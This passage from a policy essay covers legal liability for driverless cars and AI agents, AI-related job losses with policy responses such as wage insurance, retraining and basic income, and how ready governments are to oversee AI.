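If the company's car drives badly, the regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend its authorisation, but the company isn't simply prosecuted as a driver would be. It can face criminal charges if it hides safety information or gives false information. An injured person claims from the car's insurer under an earlier act, from 2018, and so doesn't have to prove what went wrong inside the software. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

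The user-in-charge can still become a moral crumple zone when the car asks them to take over, because they lose their immunity if they fail to respond in time. The act requires the car to give enough warning, but someone who has been reading for half an hour may need longer than the engineers assumed. No court has tested this, because the government said in 2025 that it aimed to have the full system running only in the second half of 2027.

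### California's permits

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles permits self-driving cars in stages. A company first needs a permit to test its cars with a safety driver, then another to test them without one, and finally a deployment permit to offer them to the public. For driverless testing, it must certify that the cars work at level 4 or 5 of automation, keep a communication link to them, give the police a plan for dealing with them, and show that it can pay $5 million in damages. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may charge for rides.

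Each stage gives the DMV evidence for deciding on the next, which is an advantage over a single examination before launch. The DMV can also return a company to an earlier stage. In October 2023 a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

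California's rules on traffic tickets were written for cars with drivers, so police had no one to ticket when a driverless car broke the law. An ordinary amendment closed this gap without requiring a new theory of responsibility. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the car's manufacturer.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo calculates that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance. Fortune reported the figure that November in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

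Waymo has an interest in the result, but it has to report its crashes to the federal safety regulator, so outsiders can check its side of the comparison. The human side involves more judgement, because many minor crashes never reach the police and Waymo has to estimate how many. Modest errors in that estimate could not explain an 82% difference. Insurance records also support the result. In a 2024 study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, the cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles.

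The evidence about deaths is much thinner, since fatal crashes are rare. If deaths occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of seeing none in $m$ miles is $e^{-\lambda m}$. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, used this to work out how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as people. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the answer is:

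$$m = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

Waymo has only just driven that far, and its cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. The Waymo did nothing wrong, but a simple count of fatal crashes includes it. Readers can be fairly confident that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers do, but less confident that they cause fewer deaths.

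### The freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that on 11 November the California DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) adds that the order covers both driverless testing and deployment.

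Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt in the closure on Route 101 and that its cars hit nothing, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). An injury rate therefore could not have revealed the problem, since crash statistics don't include a car that passes within a yard of a road worker without hitting anyone.

An average can also hide a bad result in one setting. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of Waymo's miles were on roads where its cars had 20% more injury crashes than human drivers do. The overall reduction would still be 82% if its cars had about 87% fewer on all other roads. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of its 270 million miles were on other roads.

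The DMV also had reason for concern because Waymo's cars had driven into construction zones before, on 18 May, and it had responded with restrictions and corrective measures. In June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis to fix the problem, according to a TechCrunch headline that KQED links to. One human driver misreading a row of cones doesn't make other drivers more likely to do so, but Waymo's cars share software, so the same mistake can occur wherever a closure looks similar, and three of them made it in one place.

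The ban fit the evidence. It covered freeways, where the cars had failed, and left them on city streets, where removing them might well have caused more injuries if people had driven instead. It will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action. The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo chose to stop freeway rides everywhere it offered them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

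### Agents without permits

A company that wants to release an AI agent able to spend money or change records needs no comparable permit. Governments examine some of the most advanced models before release, but they don't authorise agents for particular tasks or withdraw permission for tasks an agent does badly.

Copying the car system for AI agents would be difficult because the DMV knows which company runs each robotaxi and on which roads, whereas one agent might book a flight and then edit a company's accounts. Anyone can also run an open-source agent without the developer's knowledge, and criminals would be unlikely to apply for a permit. *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Joshua Hong, 2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance research note on a criminal campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly broke into at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 credit card records.

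In practice, the owners of accounts and websites decide what agents may do. On 13 October JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts. The German bank Scalable Capital lets customers trade through assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, but the customer must approve each trade, and the assistant can't make payments or withdraw money. These limits resemble a car's operational design domain. They are probably the most practical kind of permission at present, because a bank can enforce them no matter who made the agent.

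Private gatekeepers have commercial interests, so a shop may want to block an agent for comparing prices as well as for being dangerous. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the site. Amazon argued that Perplexity was entering its computers without authorisation, in violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and won a temporary ban in March 2026.

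The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) explains that the judges thought the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and noted that there was almost no case law on who is responsible for agents. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that Amazon asked for a rehearing, but the court left the ruling in place in September.

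The ruling is narrow. The judges didn't decide whether a developer might be liable under other laws, or whether a developer with more control over its agent would count as the party accessing the site. Amazon can still restrict agents through its terms of service. If the user is the one acting, the user may also be responsible for what the agent does.

### Who pays for an agent's mistakes

Companies have had little success in blaming their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but another page of the airline's website explained that Air Canada did not give the discount after travel. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal in British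 Columbia called this "a remarkable submission", found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is ordinary. A company is responsible for what is on its website, whether an employee or a program wrote it. The case involved no responsibility gap, but the customer had to be willing to bring it over a few hundred dollars. Many people would not be, and that may be a bigger obstacle to compensation than any philosophical problem.

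Contracts that software makes are usually valid. Almost every American state has adopted a uniform law under which two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court upheld trades that an exchange had cancelled. One program had sold cryptocurrency to others at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software. This test works for a trading program with fixed rules, but it would be harder to apply to an agent built on a language model, because its developers never chose its prices. A model law that the UN's trade-law commission adopted in 2024 instead bars a party from relying on an automated action if the party knew or should have known that the other side could not reasonably have expected it.

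Liability is harder to settle when a customer's own agent makes a mistake. JPMorgan, Citi and Bank of America have warned customers that they could be liable for such mistakes, according to Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026). American law usually limits a customer's loss from an unauthorised electronic payment to $50 if the customer reports it promptly. But that protection doesn't apply when the customer gave the means of access to the person who made the payment, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. A customer who gives an agent a password could therefore lose the protection. If a court instead treats the agent as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did under a different law, the payment may count as the customer's own, and the customer could still bear the loss. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally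 Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) calls the general question of liability "wide open".

Liability is hard to assign partly because a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out. If a shopper's instruction to buy running shoes for up to $120 were on record, the bank could refuse a $400 payment, or at least establish afterwards that the agent had exceeded the limit. Meta and the software company Sierra are developing a standard called Poppy, under which an agent would identify itself and obtain the customer's permission. The standard might establish what the customer agreed to, but somebody would still have to decide whether the bank, the shop or the agent's provider refunds the extra $280.

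### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU has had strict liability for defective products since 1985. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to show that anybody was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

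The directive largely answers Matthias's legal argument. When judges decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effects of its ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer that controls a product's updates can't escape liability by showing that the defect appeared later. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable even if it was not at fault, so a shop can't avoid a claim by saying another firm built the model.

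Victims still have to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. It isn't obvious how to apply this test to a car that crashes much less often than human drivers do. A judge could compare the car with a careful driver, with rival driverless cars, or with what its own software would have done after an available update. Waymo's 82% figure would help the company in the first comparison but would be almost irrelevant to the third. A car that drove into a second construction zone after a recall for the same fault would probably be defective by any of these standards.

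The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. If an agent's bad instructions cause a heater to start a fire, the victim can claim under the directive. If the agent buys the wrong flight, the customer has to rely on contract law or prove negligence. The directive also covers only products on the market, but some of the agents' break-ins to other organisations' systems happened during testing. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate about who should be responsible for harm at that stage.

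A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove negligence by companies that build or use AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament now disagree about whether to revive such rules. One Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The new directive already covers exploding chargers, so the better argument for further rules is that a customer's agent could empty a bank account without damaging anything else.

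## Job losses from automation and who answers for them

A pedestrian injured by a robotaxi can claim compensation, but a taxi driver who loses customers to it usually can't, because the law lets companies compete by replacing people with machines. Any help for the driver has to come from employment law or the state. How much help people will need depends on whether automation reduces the total amount of work available to them or mostly moves it elsewhere.

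### The task model

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a set of tasks that firms give to either people or machines. Automation takes some tasks away from people (the displacement effect). It can also make products cheaper, so customers buy more and firms need more people for the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). Firms may also create new tasks that suit people better than machines (the reinstatement effect).

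Suppose 100 people carry out 1,000 property surveys a year, so each survey takes a tenth of a person's working year. Software then begins to do 30% of the work.

| What happens | Surveys sold | Person-years per survey | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 1,000 | 0.10 | 100 |
| Lower prices raise sales by 20% | 1,200 | 0.07 | 84 |
| Lower prices raise sales by 50% | 1,500 | 0.07 | 105 |
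| Sales rise by 20%, and each survey brings new tasks, such as checking the software | 1,200 | 0.09 | 108 |

Without new tasks, sales have to rise by about 43% to keep all 100 people in work, since $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry about "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace people. If the software costs almost as much as the surveyors did, prices and sales hardly change, but people still lose 30% of the work. Mediocre automation can be worse for employment than excellent automation, so AI can eliminate jobs without being close to AGI.

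The example covers one industry. Customers who save money on surveys will spend it on other things, which creates work elsewhere, though not necessarily work a surveyor can do. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that automation in the model always lowers labour's share of the value produced, even when it raises employment.

One study attributes the slower growth of American employment over the three decades before it to faster displacement of workers by automation, especially in manufacturing, together with fewer new tasks for workers and slower productivity growth. It infers these changes from industry data rather than observing the tasks, so the result depends on its model. The result doesn't guarantee that new tasks will appear. If machines could match people at every cognitive task, they could do many of the new tasks too, and the past creation of tasks for workers would be a poor guide to the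 future.

### The automation debate of the 1960s

Americans had a similar argument in the 1960s. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about "cybernation", the combination of computers and self-regulating machines. The committee expected cybernation to produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labour. It argued that most people would then be unable to buy those goods, because their income came from jobs.

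The committee wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income "as a matter of right". For the transition, it proposed public works, cheap housing and 100,000 more teachers a year, and suggested using the government's licensing power to regulate the speed of automation. Two signatories, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, thought the transition programme was better suited to the old economy, because machines would take most of the new conventional jobs too.

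The committee's evidence was that unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5% during the 1960s and productivity was growing unusually fast. But a shortage of demand could also explain the unemployment, and Congress soon created a commission to investigate.

In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress agreed that change had sped up. Output per hour had grown by 2% a year from 1909 to 1947 and by 3.2% a year after that. However, the commission concluded that demand could grow fast enough to keep people in work. If productivity grows by 3.2% a year and the labour force by 1.9%, as the commission expected for the next five years, output must grow by about 5.2% a year to stop unemployment rising, with working hours unchanged. This was a demanding target, but unemployment had already fallen from 5.4% to about 4% after the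 tax cuts of 1964, with no pause in automation. The Vietnam War was also starting to raise demand, so the commission's policies were not the only cause of what followed.

The commission held that technology helps determine who loses a job, while total demand determines how many people are unemployed and for how long. It wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work" (Conversable Economist, 2014). Its members included the economist Robert Solow and the union leader Walter Reuther. Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM took part but dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers, because his company sold them.

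Congress later enacted parts of the programme, often in a narrower form and for other reasons as well.

| Recommendation in 1966 | What followed |
|---|---|
| The government should be the employer of last resort | Congress funded temporary public jobs from 1971 but ended the main programme in the early 1980s |
| A guaranteed minimum family income | The House passed President Nixon's version in 1970 but the Senate did not; Congress created an income floor for elderly and disabled people in 1972 and a tax credit for low-paid workers in 1975 |
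| Federal standards for unemployment benefits | Congress added extended benefits for periods of high unemployment in 1970 but left benefit levels to the states |
| A study of insurance for workers' pensions | Congress created a federal pension insurer in 1974 |
| Two years of free education after high school | Congress introduced grants for poorer students in 1972, but no national right to free college |

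American payrolls grew by about a third in the decade after the memorandum, so its forecast was badly wrong. But some areas had suffered serious job losses. Coal mining employment fell by 46% between 1947 and 1954, and the commission called Appalachia "evidence of our failure to cope with it".

### Labour-market evidence from 2025 and 2026

The best evidence that AI is already reducing employment concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) examined records from ADP, which runs payroll for millions of American workers. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since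 2023*, reports that an August 2026 study from the same Stanford laboratory put the shortfall for this age group at about 19%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm, so the decline can't simply reflect trouble at firms that employ many programmers. The pattern also held when they excluded technology companies. But they didn't observe which workers' tasks AI took over. Firms that hired too many people during the pandemic, or that began sending junior work abroad, might show a similar pattern.

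Studies of the whole workforce have found much smaller effects. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they ruled out average effects larger than 1% on either. Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues (2025) at Yale's Budget Lab found that the American mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than it did when computers and the internet were spreading, and that some of the change had started before ChatGPT. Both studies were done before the strongest AI agents were available.

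These results don't contradict the payroll studies. If, for illustration, young workers in the most exposed occupations make up 1% of all employment, a 19% shortfall among them reduces the total by less than 0.2%. That is too small to notice in national statistics, although the shortfall would matter a great deal to a new graduate.

Goldman Sachs has become more definite over the past year about AI's effect on jobs. *What CEOs say about AI and what they mean about layoffs* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the bank's economists still considered AI's role in layoffs modest and unproven across the wider economy. By August 2026 they found its effects on hiring "clearly visible", though limited to a narrow set of industries and workers. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a Goldman memo in late October described effects spreading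 to finance, telecommunications and administrative services. The bank also finds that, outside manufacturing, industries that use more AI tend to have weaker job growth. The correlation is statistically significant, but struggling industries may also adopt AI to save money.

### What the count of 208,000 layoffs measures

Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count includes only announced cuts for which the company named AI as the reason (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in a normal month, so the attributed cuts are about 0.3% of the total.

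Some of these attributions probably exaggerate AI's role. *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* (Clifford, 2025) reports that in late 2025 share prices were falling when companies announced layoffs. An executive therefore has a reason to present a cut as a step towards AI rather than a response to poor sales. A company may also dismiss people to pay for chips and software that don't do the work those people did. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks layoffs, says that the money for these jobs is going to AI whether or not AI is replacing the workers.

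Challenger's monthly figures also suggest that how often employers blame AI for job cuts depends on more than the technology. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, a 97% drop in five months that a change in AI's abilities can't explain. A few large announcements can dominate a month's total, and the reasons employers tend to give for layoffs can change.

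The count can also be far too low. A company can cut jobs without announcing layoffs by no longer hiring graduates or by not replacing people who leave. Goldman's own model estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June, more than twice the average rate of attributed layoffs. If a translation agency closes because its clients have started using AI, it may report a loss of business without having automated anything itself.

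Recessions make attribution even harder. Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). A company may then truthfully blame the economy for a cut, yet use software to avoid rehiring when sales recover. Market and economic conditions have already passed AI as the main reason companies give for cuts in 2026. Goldman forecasts that AI could displace one in 11 workers and regards the wave of layoffs as delayed (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). Goldman may be right, but its forecast of a delay is hard to refute until a recession comes.

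Goldman also estimates that construction jobs linked to data centres have risen 319,000 above trend since 2022. Subtracting the 208,000 job losses from this wouldn't give AI's net effect on employment, because the 208,000 is a count of announcements over 42 months and the 319,000 is an estimate relative to trend. The building work is also temporary, and few dismissed graphic designers will retrain as electricians and move to Louisiana to do it.

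### Notice and reporting

Advance notice gives workers time to look for another job while they are still being paid. Under America's WARN Act of 1988, employers with at least 100 workers must generally give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff, but they need not say whether automation caused it. New York added a question about automation to its own notice form in March 2025. Bloomberg reported that none of the employers filing in the first few months had ticked the box. No federal law required companies to report AI-related layoffs in November 2025, when Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill to make large companies report them every quarter, along with jobs left unfilled because of AI.

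The main objection is that employers would judge the cause of job losses themselves, and the boxes left empty on New York's form suggest that they would rather not name AI officially. A better rule would require figures that don't depend on this judgement, such as how many people a company employs and hires in each occupation. Researchers could then compare those figures with the company's use of AI.

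### Unemployment and wage insurance

Unemployment insurance replaces part of a lost wage while someone looks for work. The 1966 commission found that American benefits averaged about 35% of previous earnings, while several European countries paid more than half. The states still set the amounts. Most now aim for about half of previous wages, but caps lower that share for better-paid workers, and payments normally last at most 26 weeks.

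Longer job searches make the time limit on unemployment benefits more important. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that displaced workers are taking about five weeks longer to find a job, with those aged 35 and over worst affected. Economists usually object that longer benefits lead some people to search less urgently. A more basic problem in the case of AI is that unemployment insurance largely misses graduates looking for their first job, the group for which we have the best evidence of harm, because they have no previous job to insure.

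Wage insurance instead pays people who take a new job at lower pay. An American programme for workers who had lost jobs to foreign trade covered half of the drop in pay, up to $10,000 over two years, for those aged 50 and over whose new job paid less than $50,000. For someone who went from $48,000 to $36,000, half of the drop would have been $12,000 over two years, so they would have received the $10,000 maximum.

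Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people just above and just below the age limit for wage insurance. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the programme appeared to pay for itself. Critics object that it subsidises badly paid jobs and may lead people to accept one too early, but the results are among the most encouraging for any policy in this area. However, the programme covered only workers who lost jobs because of trade, and Congress let its authority to accept new workers lapse in July 2022.

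### Retraining

Retraining is the most popular remedy for job loss, but its measured results are mixed. Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (2017) reported on the US Department of Labor's large randomised evaluation of its main training programmes. Access to government-funded training had not measurably raised earnings after 30 months, but help from a career adviser had. Programmes that train people for particular employers or industries have done much better. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022) found in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* that several had raised earnings by more than a tenth, and some by about a third. But these programmes screened their applicants and mostly served low-paid workers, so the results may not carry over to a 50-year-old accountant.

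The 1966 commission also saw that if there are too few jobs, training someone at the back of the queue only moves that person ahead of somebody else. AI adds the risk that a two-year course will prepare people for work that software can do by the time they finish. The federal government still funds training through the 2014 Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, but displaced workers have no general right to that training.

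### Taxing labour, software and robots

Taxes can make a firm automate a task even when a person would cost less before tax. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated that labour faced an effective tax rate of 25.5–33.5%, compared with about 5% for software and equipment after the 2017 tax reform. Suppose a task costs $100 before tax if a person does it and $110 if software does. With a 28% tax on labour and a 5% tax on software, the firm would pay $128 for the person and $115.50 for the software, so it would choose the software even though this wastes $10 of resources.

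Equal tax treatment would remove this incentive. The government could tax software more, but that might also discourage tools that help people do their jobs. It could also tax wages less, but that would reduce its revenue. In July 2025 Congress instead lowered taxes on capital by permanently allowing firms to deduct the full cost of equipment and much software immediately. Firms already deduct wages immediately, so most of the remaining difference comes from payroll and income taxes on workers, which have no equivalent for software.

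A robot tax would go further by putting a special charge on machines that replace people, either to slow automation or to pay for help for those workers. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, found a case for a temporary one. In their model, a government should tax robots while workers who are too old to change occupation are still employed, then drop the tax once those workers retire. The practical difficulty is defining a robot. A spreadsheet replaces some clerks and helps others, and a single AI subscription may do both. The European Parliament rejected the idea in 2017. South Korea's "robot tax" of the same year was only a cut in a tax break for automation equipment, and no country appears to levy a general robot tax.

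### Basic income

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. The 1966 commission preferred to study a negative income tax, which pays less as people earn more. If the guarantee were $12,000 and fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone earning $10,000 would receive a $7,000 payment, and payments would stop at earnings of $24,000. The gradual reduction addressed the commission's complaint that welfare recipients lost a dollar of benefits for every dollar they earned, which left them little reason to take a job.

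The largest recent American experiment gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the larger payment reduced the share of people in the labour market by two percentage points, and that recipients worked about 1.3 hours less a week. The effect is modest, but three years of payments can't show how people would act if they expected the money for life.

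The larger objection to a basic income is its cost. Paying every American adult $12,000 a year would cost about $3.2 trillion, before any savings on other benefits. Most of the money would go to people who still had jobs, and a laid-off designer who had earned $70,000 would still lose most of that income. If AI displaces one worker in 11, wage and unemployment insurance would give each displaced worker far more help for the same money. A basic income makes more sense if most paid work disappears, as the Triple Revolution committee expected. No country has adopted a full basic income. Alaska comes closest, with an annual dividend from its oil fund that is far too small to live on.

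### Consultation and the Platform Work Directive

Workers can also have a say before automation takes their jobs. German works councils, which employees elect, can block software that monitors staff until they reach an agreement with the employer or an arbitration panel decides. Since 2021 they have been able to call in an expert on AI at the employer's expense. Employers object that this slows them down while competitors move ahead. A council usually can't prevent layoffs, but it can negotiate compensation. American companies have no general duty to consult workers, and the duty to bargain with a union helps few people because only about 6% of private-sector workers belong to one.

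The EU has gone furthest for people who get work through apps. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo. If a platform directs and controls people's work, the law must presume that they are employees unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive also limits algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, assess and discipline workers. Platforms may not:

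- process data about workers' emotions or private conversations;
- collect data about them while they aren't working or offering to work;
- predict whether they will join a union or take collective action;
- identify them by checking their faces or other biometric data against a database.

Platforms must tell workers which factors their systems use and how much the main ones count. A human must make any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker. The people who oversee the systems need the authority to overrule automated decisions, and platforms may not punish them for doing so. These rules protect even workers who are genuinely self-employed.

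The need for them is clear from a Human Rights Watch survey in Texas, described in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Nearly a third of the platform workers surveyed said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Germany had not published a draft. Its upper house wants delivery platforms to employ couriers directly, because many work for subcontractors (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026, *Employees without Employers*). Workers in countries that missed the deadline must rely on older laws, which can still be effective. In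 August, before the deadline, for example, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

The directive doesn't cover most employers, so a supermarket can use similar software to manage its staff without meeting these rules. It also doesn't stop a platform from replacing its drivers with robotaxis. The presumption of employment may help those drivers more than the limits on algorithms do, because redundancy pay and notice of dismissal generally go only to employees.

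## Whether institutions are ready

Twenty-three of the EU's 27 countries missed the deadline for the Platform Work Directive, although they had two years to prepare. Passing a law is only part of institutional readiness, which means having the legal powers, knowledge, staff, money and speed to govern a technology in use. A public body may have some of these and lack others, so it helps to check each separately.

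| Part of readiness | What to check |
|---|---|
| Legal power | Can the body order changes, suspend a system or impose a penalty? |
| Information | Does it know which systems are in use, and can it obtain their records? |
| Technical staff | Can its own people test what a supplier tells them? |
| Money | Does its budget cover inspections and court cases? |
| Speed | How long does it take to act on a warning? |
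| Enforcement | Has it used its powers, and did anything change? |
| Fallback | How will the service continue if someone switches the system off? |

A single missing part can make the others useless. The Australian Ombudsman had the power to investigate Robodebt in 2017, but reached the wrong conclusion because officials gave it false information. Institutions can also easily overlook the need for a fallback. If a benefits office has dismissed the clerks who knew how to process claims by hand, it can't stop faulty software without also stopping payments, so its managers may not dare to switch the system off even if they have the legal right to.

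### The pacing problem

A company can update its software overnight, while a legislature has to draft a bill, hear objections and vote, then wait for officials to write detailed rules and hire inspectors. Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert (2011) call this lag the pacing problem in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. For example, the European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

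Legislating earlier isn't a simple solution. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge pointed out that a new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is expensive.

Some lawyers think the problem is exaggerated, because courts can apply general law to machines that legislators never imagined. The American judge Frank Easterbrook argued in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996) that lawyers learn more from studying contracts and negligence than from collecting every case about horses, and that the same was true of computers. A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's mistake without relying on an AI statute. Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a clerk or a program makes the decision.

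The European Commission, in *AI Act*, its online guide to the law, acknowledges that existing laws give some protection but considers them insufficient. Its main reason is that people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether the system treated a job applicant unfairly. This is a good argument for requiring companies to keep records and explain decisions, but it doesn't justify every rule in the Act.

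Robodebt does not clearly support either side. Its arithmetic was not new and its debts were already unlawful under general law, yet it ran for four years. General law can provide the power to stop a bad system, but someone still has to discover the fault and act on it.

### Readiness indices and audits

Two well-known indices score countries on their readiness for AI. One is the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, which scores countries from 0 to 1 using a simple average of four dimensions: digital infrastructure, human capital, technological innovation and legal frameworks. The current index dates from 2023, according to the World Bank, so it doesn't cover how governments responded to the AI agents of 2026. *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready* (Vota, 2026) gives averages of 0.68 for advanced economies, 0.46 for emerging markets and 0.32 for low-income countries. Singapore, the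 United States, Denmark and the Netherlands scored highest, according to Export Finance Australia's *Advanced economies lead the way in AI preparedness*.

In a simple average, good broadband can offset weak laws. A country that scored 0.9 on each of the other dimensions and 0.3 on legal frameworks would get 0.75, well above the average for advanced economies. The legal dimension also includes how well laws adapt to digital business models, which matters much more to a company choosing where to invest than to someone whose benefit claim a computer has wrongly refused.

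The Government AI Readiness Index, from the British consultancy Oxford Insights, is closer to the subject because it assesses governments. Its 2025 edition covers 195 countries and uses 69 indicators in six groups: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. China came sixth with 75.55 points out of 100, just ahead of Singapore and South Korea, as Cruz (2025) reports. A government can publish an excellent AI strategy before it has trained any inspectors, so a high score for policy capacity doesn't guarantee a high overall rank. Egypt came 51st, with 57.5 points, although Cairo Governorate's *Egypt tops Africa in Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index 2025* notes that it scored 100 for policy capacity. The United Kingdom, Serbia and Australia also scored 100 in that group.

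Both indices help identify countries that lack electricity, computers or skilled graduates, but neither tests how a government handles an incident. An assessor could test this by reporting an invented fault in a benefits system and counting the days until someone with authority responded.

National auditors get closer to this because they examine how public bodies use the systems they have. Britain's National Audit Office (2024) surveyed public bodies for *Use of artificial intelligence in government*, and the US Government Accountability Office (2023) checked federal agencies' lists of their AI uses. The Netherlands Court of Audit (2024) counted systems in *Focus on AI in central government*. The Australian National Audit Office (2025) examined one agency in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office*. All four countries do well on at least one index.

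| Country | Index result | Auditors' findings |
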